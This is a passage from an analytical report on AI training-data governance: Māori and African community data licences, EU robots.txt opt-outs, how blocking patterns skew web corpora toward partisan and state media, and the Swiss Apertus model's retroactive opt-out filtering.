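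That criticism doesn't give OpenAI permission, but it makes it harder to describe the dispute as one community against one company. Some Māori want the language in every product as soon as possible, and others want a say first. The CARE principles call for Indigenous authority to control data but don't specify which body should hold that authority. In *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty*, Brown, West and colleagues (2026) propose placing authority at the scale that fits the data, which may be an iwi, a hapū or another Māori collective. They also find that New Zealand universities have no means of tracking the Māori research data they hold. A university would therefore have to find out what data it has before it could ask the right people about it.

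The Waikato voice was a comparatively easy case because it came from one living speaker with three known tribes. But Keegan is still negotiating with all three, and they could disagree about the same voice. At Papawai Marae, a community meeting place, Craig and others are considering an even smaller scale. They want to bring back data that outsiders took about their land and water, and host it on that land.

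## African language datasets under community licences

Te Hiku Media considers each request for its recordings separately, which takes staff and time. Some African researchers have tried to write such decisions into standard licences that any owner can attach to a dataset, with easier terms for African users than for foreign companies. They were responding to the practice of releasing datasets fully openly, which lets a technology company build products from donated recordings and give nothing back.

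Speech data in Dholuo, a language of western Kenya with 4 to 5 million speakers, is available under two sets of terms. Mozilla Data Collective's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0* offers, with no conditions, 120 hours of sentences read aloud by volunteers for a Mozilla Foundation project. Mozilla Data Collective's *DhoNam* (2025) offers another 51 hours under the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL). The Esethu Framework, a third approach, started with isiXhosa, a South African language with about 8 million native speakers.

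### Who may use the data, and who pays

Common Voice releases its recordings under CC0, a Creative Commons waiver that owners use to give up their rights in a work. Anyone may use the recordings for any purpose without payment or credit, and the owner can't add conditions later.

The legal scholars Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, present the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) as a remedy for the unfairness of treating all users alike. They developed it in 2024 with African dataset creators. Koros and Ogonjo (2025), in *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, explain that users in developing countries may use, change and share the data for free, but must credit the owner and release any modified version on the same terms. Users elsewhere must also pay or provide some other benefit before they use the data.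 According to Tarkowski (2026), in *NOODL An experiment in equitable data licensing*, a developing country is any that the World Bank does not class as high-income, and the dataset's owner decides the benefit, which could be money, access to computers or a share in the development work.

*The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) divides users by purpose first. Anyone may use the data for research and other non-commercial work. Companies need a separate commercial licence and pay a fee, which the owners waive for African entities. A company counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if it operates elsewhere but its largest shareholding is African.

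| | Common Voice (CC0) | NOODL | Esethu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free use | Everyone | Users in developing countries | Everyone for non-commercial use; African entities for commercial use |
| Payment or other benefit | None | Users in high-income countries, before use | Non-African companies, for commercial use |
| Where the money goes | No fees | To the dataset's owner; the licence leaves the details open | Only into new datasets in isiXhosa or, by agreement, other African languages |
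| Breach | No conditions to breach | Rights end automatically, but return if the user corrects the breach within 30 days | A similar 30-day rule for non-commercial use; the published extracts of the commercial agreement have no breach clause |

It is unclear whether a Kenyan company may sell a product made with NOODL data in Kenya. Okorie and Omino write that African users may use the data commercially only outside Africa and developing nations, and cannot sell the results to their own community. Tarkowski finds no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text. If Okorie and Omino's account is right, a startup in Kisumu could charge customers in London for a Dholuo voice assistant but would have to offer it free in Kenya. The community would not have to pay for products built from its own language, but local companies would lose the market where they have the greatest advantage.

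Dividing users by country also produces some odd results. Tarkowski points out that China gets the developing-country terms, although some of the largest AI companies are Chinese. If China became a high-income country, its users would have five years to adjust. Te Hiku would owe a benefit because New Zealand is rich. During NOODL's consultation, people at Lelapa AI, a South African research company, argued for separating Africa from the rest of the world instead, as their own Esethu licence does.

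A licence that ends on breach helps only if the owner discovers the breach, and it is hard to tell from a finished speech model which recordings its developer used. A court might also rule that AI training needs no permission under copyright law. Okorie and Omino note that a data licence can rest on contract or confidentiality as well as copyright, but a contract, like Te Hiku's agreements, binds only those who accept it.

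### Little sign of use so far

In April 2026, Tarkowski found no significant use of NOODL beyond DhoNam. Neither Tarkowski nor Rajab and colleagues report a licence sale, a payment or a benefit from a foreign company. They also don't name any large developer that left a dataset out of a model because of the licence terms. These licences could plausibly keep data out of the largest models while letting local ones use it, but this is still a prediction.

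The terms on DhoNam's page are also milder than the licence. NOODL requires a benefit before use, but the page only "encourages" users from developed countries to form partnerships, with suggestions such as translation tools, scholarships and support for community businesses. The page lists no price, so a company that wanted to comply would have to ask the Maseno Centre for Applied Artificial Intelligence, the Kenyan university centre that manages the dataset, what it owed. The page does, however, forbid users to re-share the recordings, although NOODL allows sharing.

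Esethu's first dataset, the Vuk'uzenzele isiXhosa Speech Dataset, has 10 hours of speech from eight people. Rajab and colleagues used it to adapt MMS, a speech recognition model from Meta that covers over 1,000 languages. They trained on four speakers, used two for checks during development and tested on the other two. The share of words the model got wrong fell from 35.6% to 31.0%, though the test was very small, with only 40 minutes of speech. They published the adapted models, so local data has led to local models in at least this case, though the dataset's creators did the adaptation themselves and started from an American company's free model.

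They also project that licence fees could increase the dataset from 10 hours to 893 within a year. The stated assumptions don't seem to produce that figure. Monthly revenue starts at 1% of the cost of creating the dataset and grows by 20% each quarter, so the year's total would be

$$3 \times (1 + 1.2 + 1.44 + 1.728)\% \approx 16\%$$

of the original cost. At the same cost per hour, this would pay for less than two more hours of speech. The projection may include sales or savings that they do not describe, but it is no evidence that the scheme can support itself.

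A large company that finds these terms inconvenient has other sources. For Dholuo, it can use the Common Voice recordings, although volunteers have confirmed only 30 of the 120 hours as correct readings. It can also pay for its own collection. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* announced an openly licensed speech collection that includes Dholuo. The partners who collected the recordings keep ownership of them, but the open licence leaves them little say over who uses the data.

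Mozilla no longer releases datasets only into the public domain. Maseno University describes a pilot in which Dholuo speakers helped design a community licence for Common Voice, and the Mozilla Data Collective, a newer platform, hosts datasets under various terms. More choice can create confusion. The platform's *ddd-kenya-luhya-70hrs-asr* (2026) carries a Creative Commons licence that permits commercial use and redistribution, but its page limits the Luhya recordings to research and bans redistribution without written permission. Developers who read only the licence label might miss these restrictions, and a cautious developer would probably avoid such a dataset.

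Models would learn almost nothing about what Luo or Xhosa people value from the DhoNam and isiXhosa datasets, even if every developer used them. The isiXhosa speakers read from a South African government magazine, and DhoNam's speakers read sentences on a screen about subjects such as farming, health care and robotics. These recordings can teach a model how people pronounce words, but any opinions in them belong to whoever wrote the sentences. DhoNam's page stresses the Luo tradition of storytelling and song, but none of the dataset's 59 speakers is 60 or older and almost half are under 30.

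Speech recognition could indirectly affect the values a language model learns, because a developer could transcribe radio debates, sermons and family stories with it and then train the model on the transcripts. The terms on those recordings would matter much more than the terms on a few dozen hours of sentences read aloud.

### Machine translation fills small Wikipedias

Smart and colleagues partly explain why written text is scarce. Many communities use their language mainly in speech, and in former colonies people often need a European language to access courts, schools and government. Professional writers therefore have reason to write in English or French.

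Wikipedia is one of the few large sources of text in many small languages, and machines now write much of it. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* reported in September 2025 that volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. These estimates could be well off, but even at 40%, a developer training a model on these editions would be drawing a large share of the text from another program's output.

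The "spiral" in the title is a feedback loop. A translation program trained on little text in a language makes mistakes, people post its output on Wikipedia, and developers collect the articles to train the next program. The errors can include false statements as well as bad grammar. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that Wikipedia editors restricted some paid translators after finding that AI had swapped sources and added unsupported sentences.

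Even a good translation can be a problem for a model's values. An accurate translation of an English article on marriage keeps the original's examples and its assumptions about which customs need explaining. A model trained on it would learn to discuss marriage fluently in the African language, but from an English-speaking editor's point of view. This conclusion is based on how such models learn. The volunteers estimated how much text was translated but did not test any model's values.

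Community licences could make this problem worse for some models, though they did not cause it, since Wikipedia's text is open and most of these languages had little writing online before NOODL existed. Suppose a language has 1,000 Wikipedia articles, half of them machine translations, and 1,000 stories and news reports of similar length by its speakers, so that translations make up a quarter of the total. If a foreign company won't accept the licence on the speakers' own writing, it trains on Wikipedia alone, and translations make up half of its corpus. For a local developer with access to everything, the share is still a quarter. The licence would have worked as intended, and the local model would probably reflect the speakers better, but people using the foreign company's chatbot would get the worse model.

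Much authentic material is also out of reach because it sits on paper or in formats that developers can't use. Marivate (2026), in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, uses the term "language data flaring" to compare neglected African archives to the natural gas that oil companies burn off as waste. Scanning and transcribing this material would add speakers' own words to the corpus under any licence, if somebody pays for the work and the communities agree to it.

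### The same few speakers do most of the work

Fluent speakers also have to check what a model produces, and for many languages few are available to do so. Marivate calls this the annotation scarcity paradox, in which developers' capacity to build models grows faster than the supply of people who can judge them. Anyone literate in the language can count the correct words in a transcript, but judging whether a chatbot's advice to a grieving family is appropriate requires knowing how families in that place mourn.

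Of Africa's 2,144 languages, Marivate counts at least 150 with some form of speech recognition, 64 in a major benchmark and 20 with a regional language model. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, averaged 59% on that benchmark. Newer models may well score higher, but roughly 2,000 languages have no comparable score because no benchmark covers them.

Community control adds to the work of building a dataset. Someone has to explain the licence options to speakers, agree on what benefit to ask for, respond to companies and watch for misuse. Marivate supports such control but concedes that it takes time and trust, which slows the growth of datasets. The community representatives who helped choose DhoNam's licence also took part in creating the dataset. Their involvement probably led to a better-informed choice, but relying on the same people for both tasks means that a project can run out of willing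 people while there is still material to record.

Marivate's paper is a narrative review that does not measure how many hours any group of speakers works, and Marivate is affiliated with Lelapa AI, the company behind Esethu. Still, the argument is plausible, and it also applies to open projects. Volunteers in long campaigns tire and drop out, and those who remain may be disproportionately emigrants or people with good internet access. Some of the same regions also supply underpaid feedback workers to large AI laboratories.

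Developers can reduce the burden by using another language model as the judge, but that model was usually trained on just as little of the language. They can also estimate which test questions best separate strong models from weak ones and ask speakers about only those. This works well for questions with a correct answer but poorly for questions of value, because a question on which speakers disagree may look like a bad test item, even though a pluralistic model needs to learn that disagreement. Marivate wants researchers to report such disagreement instead of averaging it away, which requires several judges for each question and therefore more speakers, who are already scarce.

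### Open release or conditions

Supporters of open data can point out that it is easy to use. Slator's *New Dataset for Low-Resource Kenyan Language Tackles AI Exclusion* reports that the researchers who collected 120 hours of Dholuo, along with recordings in Kalenjin and Kidaw'ida, urged developers to take advantage of "unrestricted access". A student or a small company can start work the same day without asking a lawyer what counts as a benefit. African developers also gain from what others release openly, as Lelapa AI did when it adapted Meta's model. A Dholuo speaker who dictates messages on an ordinary phone is better off if the phone's maker has used good Dholuo data.

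But speakers may not benefit when others use their data. Mozilla Foundation's *Creating Community Driven Datasets* (2023), a report with the German development agency GIZ, describes the future benefits of a public voice dataset to a community as "indirect and uncertain". Okorie and Omino illustrate the worst case with a composite story in which African researchers build a dataset in 20 languages, their funder releases it under CC0, and a large technology company turns it into a translation tool that local schools can't afford. The story draws on conversations with researchers between 2019 and 2024, but it does not document a particular company doing this.

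Okorie and Omino base their legal argument on a South African case about copyright and blind readers. The Constitutional Court reasoned that the law could not require permission as if blind and sighted readers had equal access to books. Okorie and Omino argue that a licence likewise shouldn't treat a Kenyan startup and a company with vast computing power as equals. The comparison is imperfect because removing the permission requirement gives blind readers more books, whereas NOODL restricts rich users without giving the startup any data it couldn't have used under CC0.

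The startup might gain time. Tarkowski argues that well-funded companies can turn open data into products so quickly that they take the market before local developers are ready. If so, delaying foreign companies has some value even if they never pay. This argument is weaker for Dholuo, because a foreign company that refuses NOODL's terms can start with the Common Voice recordings. Licence conditions give a community real bargaining power only if its data is hard to replace, which is more likely for an archive of elders' stories than for sentences that any fluent speaker can read aloud.

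Some advocates of openness accuse NOODL of enclosing a resource that should belong to everyone. Tarkowski, whose report the Mozilla Foundation commissioned, replies that the licence is neither proprietary nor closed. That may make little practical difference to a researcher in Berlin who must negotiate a benefit before opening the files. But without a conditional licence, some datasets would not be released at all. Rajab and colleagues cite a Namibian project that produced more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga with English translations, then withheld them because no available licence would benefit the people who had made them. A conditional licence could give developers access to a dataset like that.

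Comparing usefulness also leaves out whether speakers chose the licence terms. Tarkowski cites a 2025 article in which Okorie criticises funders' power to set the terms, typically CC0, for African datasets. In the same article, Okorie recalls a workshop exercise that showed many people in language technology were using open licences without fully understanding them. Communities can still choose open release, and many people will. But a funder's requirement is poor evidence that speakers consented, and speakers have a claim to decide even if the resulting models are less accurate. NOODL only partly secures that claim, because it gives the decision to the dataset's owner, often a university or a company, and its drafters only hope that the owner will consult the speakers.

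A community can drop licence conditions later, but it cannot add them to recordings it has already released under CC0. The Dholuo representatives who chose NOODL in 2025 could apply it only to the new recordings, so the 120 hours on Common Voice remain free for any company to use.

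## Website opt-outs and who is left in the web crawl

The licence on the newer Dholuo recordings sets terms that a company must meet before it uses them. The European Union's rule for websites instead puts the burden on rightholders, since developers may copy any page they can lawfully open unless the rightholder has already objected. Few site owners object, and those who do tend to run larger and more reliable sites, so their refusals leave a smaller share of text from such sites in the crawl.

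### What European law requires

A 2019 EU copyright directive has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text or other data. Article 4 lets anyone with lawful access to works copy them for this purpose, including a company building a commercial model. Rightholders can opt out by expressly reserving this use in an appropriate manner, such as a machine-readable signal for online content. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and comply with these reservations.

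Member states have written the rule into their own laws differently. *Who sets the consent signal?*, by Marcin Lawenda of a Polish computing centre, compares five of them. German law recognises only machine-readable reservations for online works, Polish law also requires metadata, and Slovak law does not specify a form. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeal court said it was disputed whether a reservation in ordinary language is enough. The European Commission asked for views on which technical protocols developers should recognise, but had not published a list by October 2026.

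The EU's highest court also hasn't decided whether the exception covers AI training. In its first case on generative AI, Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news portals, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot. *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) explains that Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General who advises the judges before they rule, recommended in November that they reject the two questions about training, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained on the company's articles. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) considers the questions anyway. It treats training as involving copies of protected works, and finds that these copies neither conflict with normal exploitation of the works nor unreasonably harm rightholders. That reasoning favours applying the exception, and with it the opt-out,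 but the judges are free to disagree.

The European Parliament has urged new rules to protect creative works from AI training, according to Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026). Creative Commons, the organisation behind the open licences of that name, complains in its submission *Key Issues* (2026) that there is no agreed standard for opting out and that developers don't respect the existing tools. It proposes an EU registry of opt-outs.

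### How robots.txt carries a refusal

In each country Lawenda studied, more than 93% of opt-outs rely mainly on robots.txt, a file whose rules each name a crawler and list the parts of the site it should not visit. An owner can refuse GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, and still allow Google's search crawler. Owners also often refuse CCBot, which belongs to Common Crawl, a non-profit whose archive of web pages is the source for most public training corpora. In 2025 the network company Cloudflare introduced a signal that lets owners specify a use instead of a crawler, so one line can allow search and refuse AI training.

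Blocking crawlers by name is error-prone because website owners have to know what each company calls its crawler. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, found that 4.5% of websites disallowed names that Anthropic says it does not use but left out the real one, ClaudeBot. Those owners presumably thought they had opted out. Among the sites in Lawenda's data that opt out by naming crawlers, the share that name only one operator's crawlers ranges from 20% in Poland to 42% in Slovakia. An Amsterdam court held in 2024 that a file excluding only certain AI crawlers was insufficient, so opting out this way may have no legal force.

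Compliance with opt-outs is voluntary, but *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites two studies in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed them. The paper also notes that a page's text can still enter the training data if a chatbot fetches the page for a user with a crawler the site hasn't blocked and the company trains on users' chats.

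A refusal also doesn't remove copies that a crawler has already made. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied FineWeb-Edu, a public corpus of pages that an automatic classifier rated as educational. Over 20% of the text collected before 2024 came from domains that barred Common Crawl from those pages by August 2025. The developers of Apertus, a Swiss model, applied later refusals to older copies, so Apertus helps to test whether honouring opt-outs weakens a model.

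### Whose decision the signal records

In October 2026, Lawenda crawled every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on lists drawn mainly from recent Common Crawl archives. Of 3,445,751 reachable sites, 45,837 opted out of AI training. The rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Lawenda compared the sites' opt-out files with templates used by website platforms and hosting companies. Defaults set by these companies accounted for 15% to 78% of the opt-outs, depending on the country.

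The 78% is the Czech figure, and almost all of it comes from Shoptet, a platform for online shops. Its default settings allow search engines but opt out of AI training. Lawenda checked archived copies of 25 shops and found that the opt-out appeared on 23 of them between mid-August and mid-September 2026. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech opt-out rate would be 0.84%, so one company's software update probably raised the country's rate more than fourfold within weeks.

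| Provider | How the opt-out works | Share of its sites with the opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (Polish shops) | On unless the owner changes it | 95.2% |
| Shoptet (Czech shops) | On unless the owner changes it | 60.3% |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | Owner switches it on | 0.32% to 2.09% |
| Squarespace | Owner switches it on | 0.19% |

The Czech opt-out rate is five times the German one, but platforms account for 90% of the difference in Lawenda's statistical model, so the rates don't show that Czech site owners object to AI training five times as often. A shopkeeper who left the default alone may approve of it, may not care, or may never have seen the setting. Nor can we infer the views of a Squarespace owner who has never opened the relevant menu. Longpre and colleagues likewise decline to treat a missing restriction as consent. Asking people directly would give better evidence.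 Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked customers with new domains whether to block AI crawlers.

In the Hamburg case, an image agency made the reservation, and the court treated it as the photographer's own because the agency held a licence and acted under a contract. Someone who comments on a forum usually has no comparable arrangement for passing on their wishes about AI training. It is still legally unsettled whether a platform's default counts as the rightholder's own decision.

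A developer still has good reason to honour an opt-out set by default. People routinely leave such choices to a service they pay, and many would probably want protection they hadn't thought to request. But a robots.txt file is an instruction from whoever controls the site, so the number of these files is poor evidence of how many people object.

Lawenda's figures overstate the role of platforms because they come from lists based on Common Crawl. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so sites that block its crawler rarely appear in its archive or on any list made from it, a problem that affects much research on the web. Slovakia's registry publishes all of its domain names, so Lawenda could compare the list with a random sample of 10,000 domains. Of the 7,787 that were reachable, 4.30% opted out, against 2.94% of the sites on the Common Crawl list, which missed about a third of the opt-outs. Platform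 and hosting defaults produced only 30% of the opt-outs in the random sample, compared with 71% on the list, and 47% were in files that seemed to be written for one site. Deliberate refusal is therefore more common than the lists suggest, although Lawenda's checks found that many of the files that seemed individual looked automatically generated. The other four registries don't publish their domains, so the size of the error there is unknown.

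Shoptet's default probably has little effect on the values a model learns, because descriptions of shoes and coffee machines contain few opinions about family or government. It could affect how well a model writes Czech or Slovak, which Lawenda did not test. The opt-outs most likely to affect a model's values come from sites that publish news and opinion.

### Reliable news sites refuse most often

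In April 2024, Longpre and colleagues audited the domains behind three public training corpora. Among the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text, 26.5% completely barred at least one of the AI-related crawlers in the audit, compared with 3.4% of a random sample of domains from the same corpora. Half of these 2,000 domains were news sites or periodicals, compared with about 5% of the random sample. Within the largest sources, the share of news text on sites with such a bar rose from 3% to nearly 45% in a year. Longpre and colleagues expected corpora that respected these restrictions to shift from news and forums towards the websites of organisations and shops.

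Reputable news sites have sinceblocked AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites have. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, drawn from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates outlets for accuracy and political leaning. Among sites with a valid robots.txt file in May 2025, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023.

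The list had 3,299 working reputable sites and 672 working misinformation sites, a ratio of 4.9 to 1. About 52.5% of the reputable sites with a robots.txt file barred GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, compared with 4.8% of the misinformation sites. If GPTBot skipped every site that barred it, about 1,630 reputable and 650 misinformation sites would remain, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. Misinformation sites would go from about one in six of the available sites to more than one in four. This rough calculation ignores how much each site publishes, and the list is not a random sample of news.

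Larger sites have more staff to manage crawler restrictions, which could explain part of the gap. But Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that popularity did not fully explain it. Of 14 working misinformation sites among the 10,000 most visited domains, ten placed no limits on AI crawlers.

The gap almost disappears for another kind of refusal, in which the server doesn't deliver the page. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each homepage under the name ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused. For a second crawler name associated with Anthropic, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. Misinformation sites are therefore less open in practice than their robots.txt files imply. Their operators may be using security services that block many kinds of automated visitors, though the study did not examine their reasons.

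Blocking also varies with politics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used ratings from the same organisation for 3,668 outlets and found that 58.0% of politically neutral outlets blocked GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. They also placed 15,200 domains on a scale according to whether registered Democrats or Republicans in the United States had shared their links on Twitter. This measure gave a more symmetrical result, with GPTBot blocked by 18.5% of domains with a mixed audience and about 7% of domains with a strongly partisan audience on either side. In September 2022, before ChatGPT's release, mixed and partisan domains had blocked Common Crawl at nearly the same low rate, so the difference is recent.

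This matters because partisan sites discuss the same people in different terms. In text from sites shared mainly by Republicans, the words that stood out in sentences mentioning "transgender" were "children", "women" and "school". On sites shared mainly by Democrats, they were "people", "LGBTQ" and "rights". A model trained on fewer articles from sites with mixed audiences will learn relatively more from these two vocabularies. It could still present both sides when asked, but it would have fewer examples of how people write about the subject for readers who disagree.

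Changes in actual corpora are consistent with this concern but less dramatic. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined FineWeb, a cleaned English corpus made from Common Crawl. The share of its text from strongly partisan domains rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025, and the share from outlets rated high for factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. They do not claim that opt-outs caused either change. Elsewhere in the paper they report much larger increases in partisan text, so the direction of the change is better supported than its size. They also looked for a decline in educational quality, but the share of FineWeb that passed the threshold for educational text rose slightly, from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards.

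None of these three studies tested a model's answers. How much the answers change will depend on the developer, because a site can block some companies and allow others. The Washington Post and Le Monde allow OpenAI's crawlers under licensing deals and block others. Longpre and colleagues found that 91.5% of sites that barred any AI-related crawler barred OpenAI's, while only about half barred Meta's. A rich company can license much of the reliable news it has lost, while a university or a small open-source project that respects opt-outs has to use the data that remains.

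Newspapers have strong reasons to opt out. They pay for reporting, may lose readers to chatbots that summarise their articles, and have no duty to keep a developer's corpus balanced. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest that developers correct the skew by sampling the remaining pages differently, for example by taking less from the kinds of sites that seldom opt out. This would respect every opt-out, but it can't replace reporting that no remaining site has published.

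### State media in English

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider et al., 2026) examines a narrower type of publisher over a longer period. Its dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles extracted from FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2. The articles come from outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. Li and colleagues classified the outlets using ratings from State Media Monitor, a database that assesses funding, ownership and editorial control. They counted outlets such as Russia's RT and China's Xinhua as controlled, and public broadcasters such as the BBC as independent.

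The controlled share of English state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to about 60% around 2016, when the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady. The share reached 82% by the end of 2024 and 93% by mid-2025. Li and colleagues attribute this later jump to independent outlets opting out of crawls, because the number of independent pages fell several-fold while the number of controlled pages changed far less.

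Approximate page counts, calculated from the totals and shares for the first and last crawls, do not suggest that government propaganda has flooded the English web, although the percentages alone could.

| | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All English pages in the crawl | 215 million | 197 million |
| State media as a share of all pages | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Pages from controlled outlets | about 300,000 | about 350,000 |
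| Pages from independent outlets | about 470,000 | about 20,000 |

Controlled outlets supplied about 0.14% of all English pages at the start and 0.18% at the end. The bigger change was that about 95% of the independent pages disappeared. Such a small part of the training data is unlikely to determine a model's general outlook. The loss could matter more on a subject that few others write about, such as a minor border dispute. Experiments have shown that state media can alter a model's answers.

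The claim that these outlets opted out is an inference from page counts. It fits the spread of robots.txt restrictions among reputable news sites, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that changes in what Common Crawl collects could also affect the trend. They also applied State Media Monitor's 2025 ratings to every earlier year. In 2025 the database moved the US Agency for Global Media, which includes Voice of America, from independent to controlled, and American outlets supply more of the English pages than any other country's outlets. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share still rises substantially, from 33% to 82%, but the 93% figure is not a precise measure of government control.

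### Languages in which state media supply much of the web

State media make up a much larger share of the web in some smaller languages. The table gives examples from FineWeb-2, which runs to mid-2024. The last two columns don't always add up to 100% because some outlets have no rating.

| Language | State media, share of all pages | Of these, controlled | Of these, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
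| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 0% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% | 0% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 1.6% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% | 97.4% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 14.9% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 6.4% | 0% | 100% |

These shares probably depend more on how much other people write in each language than on opt-outs. Russian and Chinese state media publish a great deal, but they account for only 1.0% and 0.2% of pages in those languages because so many other people write in them. The Uyghur collection has only about 166,000 pages, so a few busy newsrooms can supply a large part of it.

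The 17.8% figure for Uyghur combines the outlets of all governments, and the 2025 ratings count Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster with a long-running Uyghur service, as controlled. This means that neither the full figure nor the controlled part of it measures the Chinese government's share. These pages are all state-funded, and a model trained on them may learn from two governments with opposite accounts of Uyghur life. Ordinary Uyghur speakers' views on religion or family could differ from those of both governments.

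An outlet rated "independent" may not belong to the people who speak its language. Hausa is a major language of northern Nigeria, yet Nigeria's state outlets supply only 323 pages in all languages other than English, so most of the roughly 40,000 Hausa pages must come from broadcasters based abroad. Hausa journalists may well write these pages, but editors abroad help decide which stories they cover.

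In languages such as Scottish Gaelic, all the state-media pages come from the kind of outlet that has largely disappeared from the English crawl. If Gaelic broadcasters opted out too, a new crawl would lose around 14,000 of its 222,000 Gaelic pages. That is about 6% of the pages, but the loss in quality could be greater, since professional writing is valuable in a language where machine translation and poor text fill much of the web. Te Hiku Media accepted a similar loss for Māori after elders of the region met and decided what to do with the archive. A national broadcaster, by contrast, might withdraw its Gaelic pages through a policy it wrote to protect its English news. The robots.txt format would let it treat the two differently, but site owners seldom make such distinctions. When reputable news sites in Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' data named an AI crawler, they blocked it from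 the entire site 98.4% of the time.

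## Apertus, a Swiss model that honours opt-outs retroactively

The team behind the Swiss model Apertus deleted its old copies of websites whose owners had since blocked AI crawlers. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built the model with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

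The Apertus team published its code, its data recipes and the principles it used in post-training. Outsiders can therefore trace how an opt-out in a robots.txt file affected the training corpus, and examine whether, and how much, the model's values depend on the text that remained.

### Applying new refusals to old copies

The team ranked web domains by how much text they had supplied to FineWeb and FineWeb-2, and took the top million English domains and the top million non-English ones. In January 2025 it fetched the robots.txt file of every domain that still responded. It searched these files for the names of eleven AI crawlers and for rules that bar every crawler. If a site blocked even one of the eleven, the team deleted the blocked text from all crawls made between 2013 and 2024. It treated sites without a readable file as usable.

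Applying opt-outs retroactively removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. FineWeb-Edu, a collection of English educational pages, shrank from 4.9 to 4.5 trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). FineWeb-2, which covers other languages, shrank from 47 to 45 trillion. Most of the non-English text removed was in the larger European languages.

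Treating a refusal to one company as a refusal to all makes the filter much stricter. Of the removed English documents the team counted, apparently only a sample, 82% came from sites that blocked OpenAI's crawler, 44% from sites that blocked Anthropic's and 18% from sites that blocked Meta's. A developer that obeyed only the rules addressed to its own crawler could keep much of this text.

A filter run seven months later would probably have deleted considerably more, judging by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's figures for August 2025, though their method was somewhat different.

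For most of the 1,811 languages in the corpus, random sampling removed far more text than opt-outs did. The 40 largest languages in FineWeb-2 account for 97.6% of its documents, which leaves the other 1,771 with about 62,000 each on average. In the 20 languages with the most resources, the team kept the third of pages that a classifier rated best. To preserve the proportions between languages, it then took a random third of the pages in all the others, and a tenth in the last two stages of pretraining. A language with 60,000 pages would have supplied about 20,000 in the earlier stages, although none of its speakers had asked for the rest to be left out.

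The toxicity filter covers only nine languages: English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese. For each, the team trained a classifier on examples of violent language and of bias about origin, gender, sexuality, religion or disability, then deleted the highest-scoring 5% of pages. It exempted some collections, including FineWeb-Edu. Abuse of local minorities in the other 1,800 or so languages stayed in the corpus. The classifiers may also have removed pages whose writers quoted insults in order to object to them.

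### People whom a robots.txt test cannot protect

A small community's website may supply too little text to reach either list of a million domains, in which case nobody reads its robots.txt file and its pages stay in the corpus. Taking a website down is a stronger refusal than adding a line to robots.txt, but it gives no protection because a domain that no longer responds counts as usable.

Like any opt-out, the filter also protects people who write on sites they don't own, or whom others write about, only if the site's owner objects. The team replaced email addresses, bank account numbers and internet addresses with markers throughout most of the corpus, but names, family histories and sacred stories remain.

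Licence terms can also keep a community's data out of Apertus. The team wanted businesses to be able to build on the model, so for post-training it accepted only datasets whose licences allow redistribution and commercial use, and it excluded non-commercial and share-alike licences. This would rule out data under two African licences, NOODL because modified versions must carry the same terms and Esethu because companies outside Africa must pay. The exclusion respects the owners' conditions, but it also means that a publicly funded university project can't use data that the owners would let universities use for free.

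The number of post-training examples for a language reflects whether someone worked on that language. About 46,000 of the 4.2 million examples concern Romansh, a Swiss national language with roughly 60,000 speakers. The team assembled these partly from the online dictionaries of Lia Rumantscha, an organisation that promotes the language. All African languages together have 7,339 examples. Another 884,000 examples are questions and answers based on Wikipedia in many languages, but much of the text in some small editions is machine-translated.

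### What a model loses without the opted-out text

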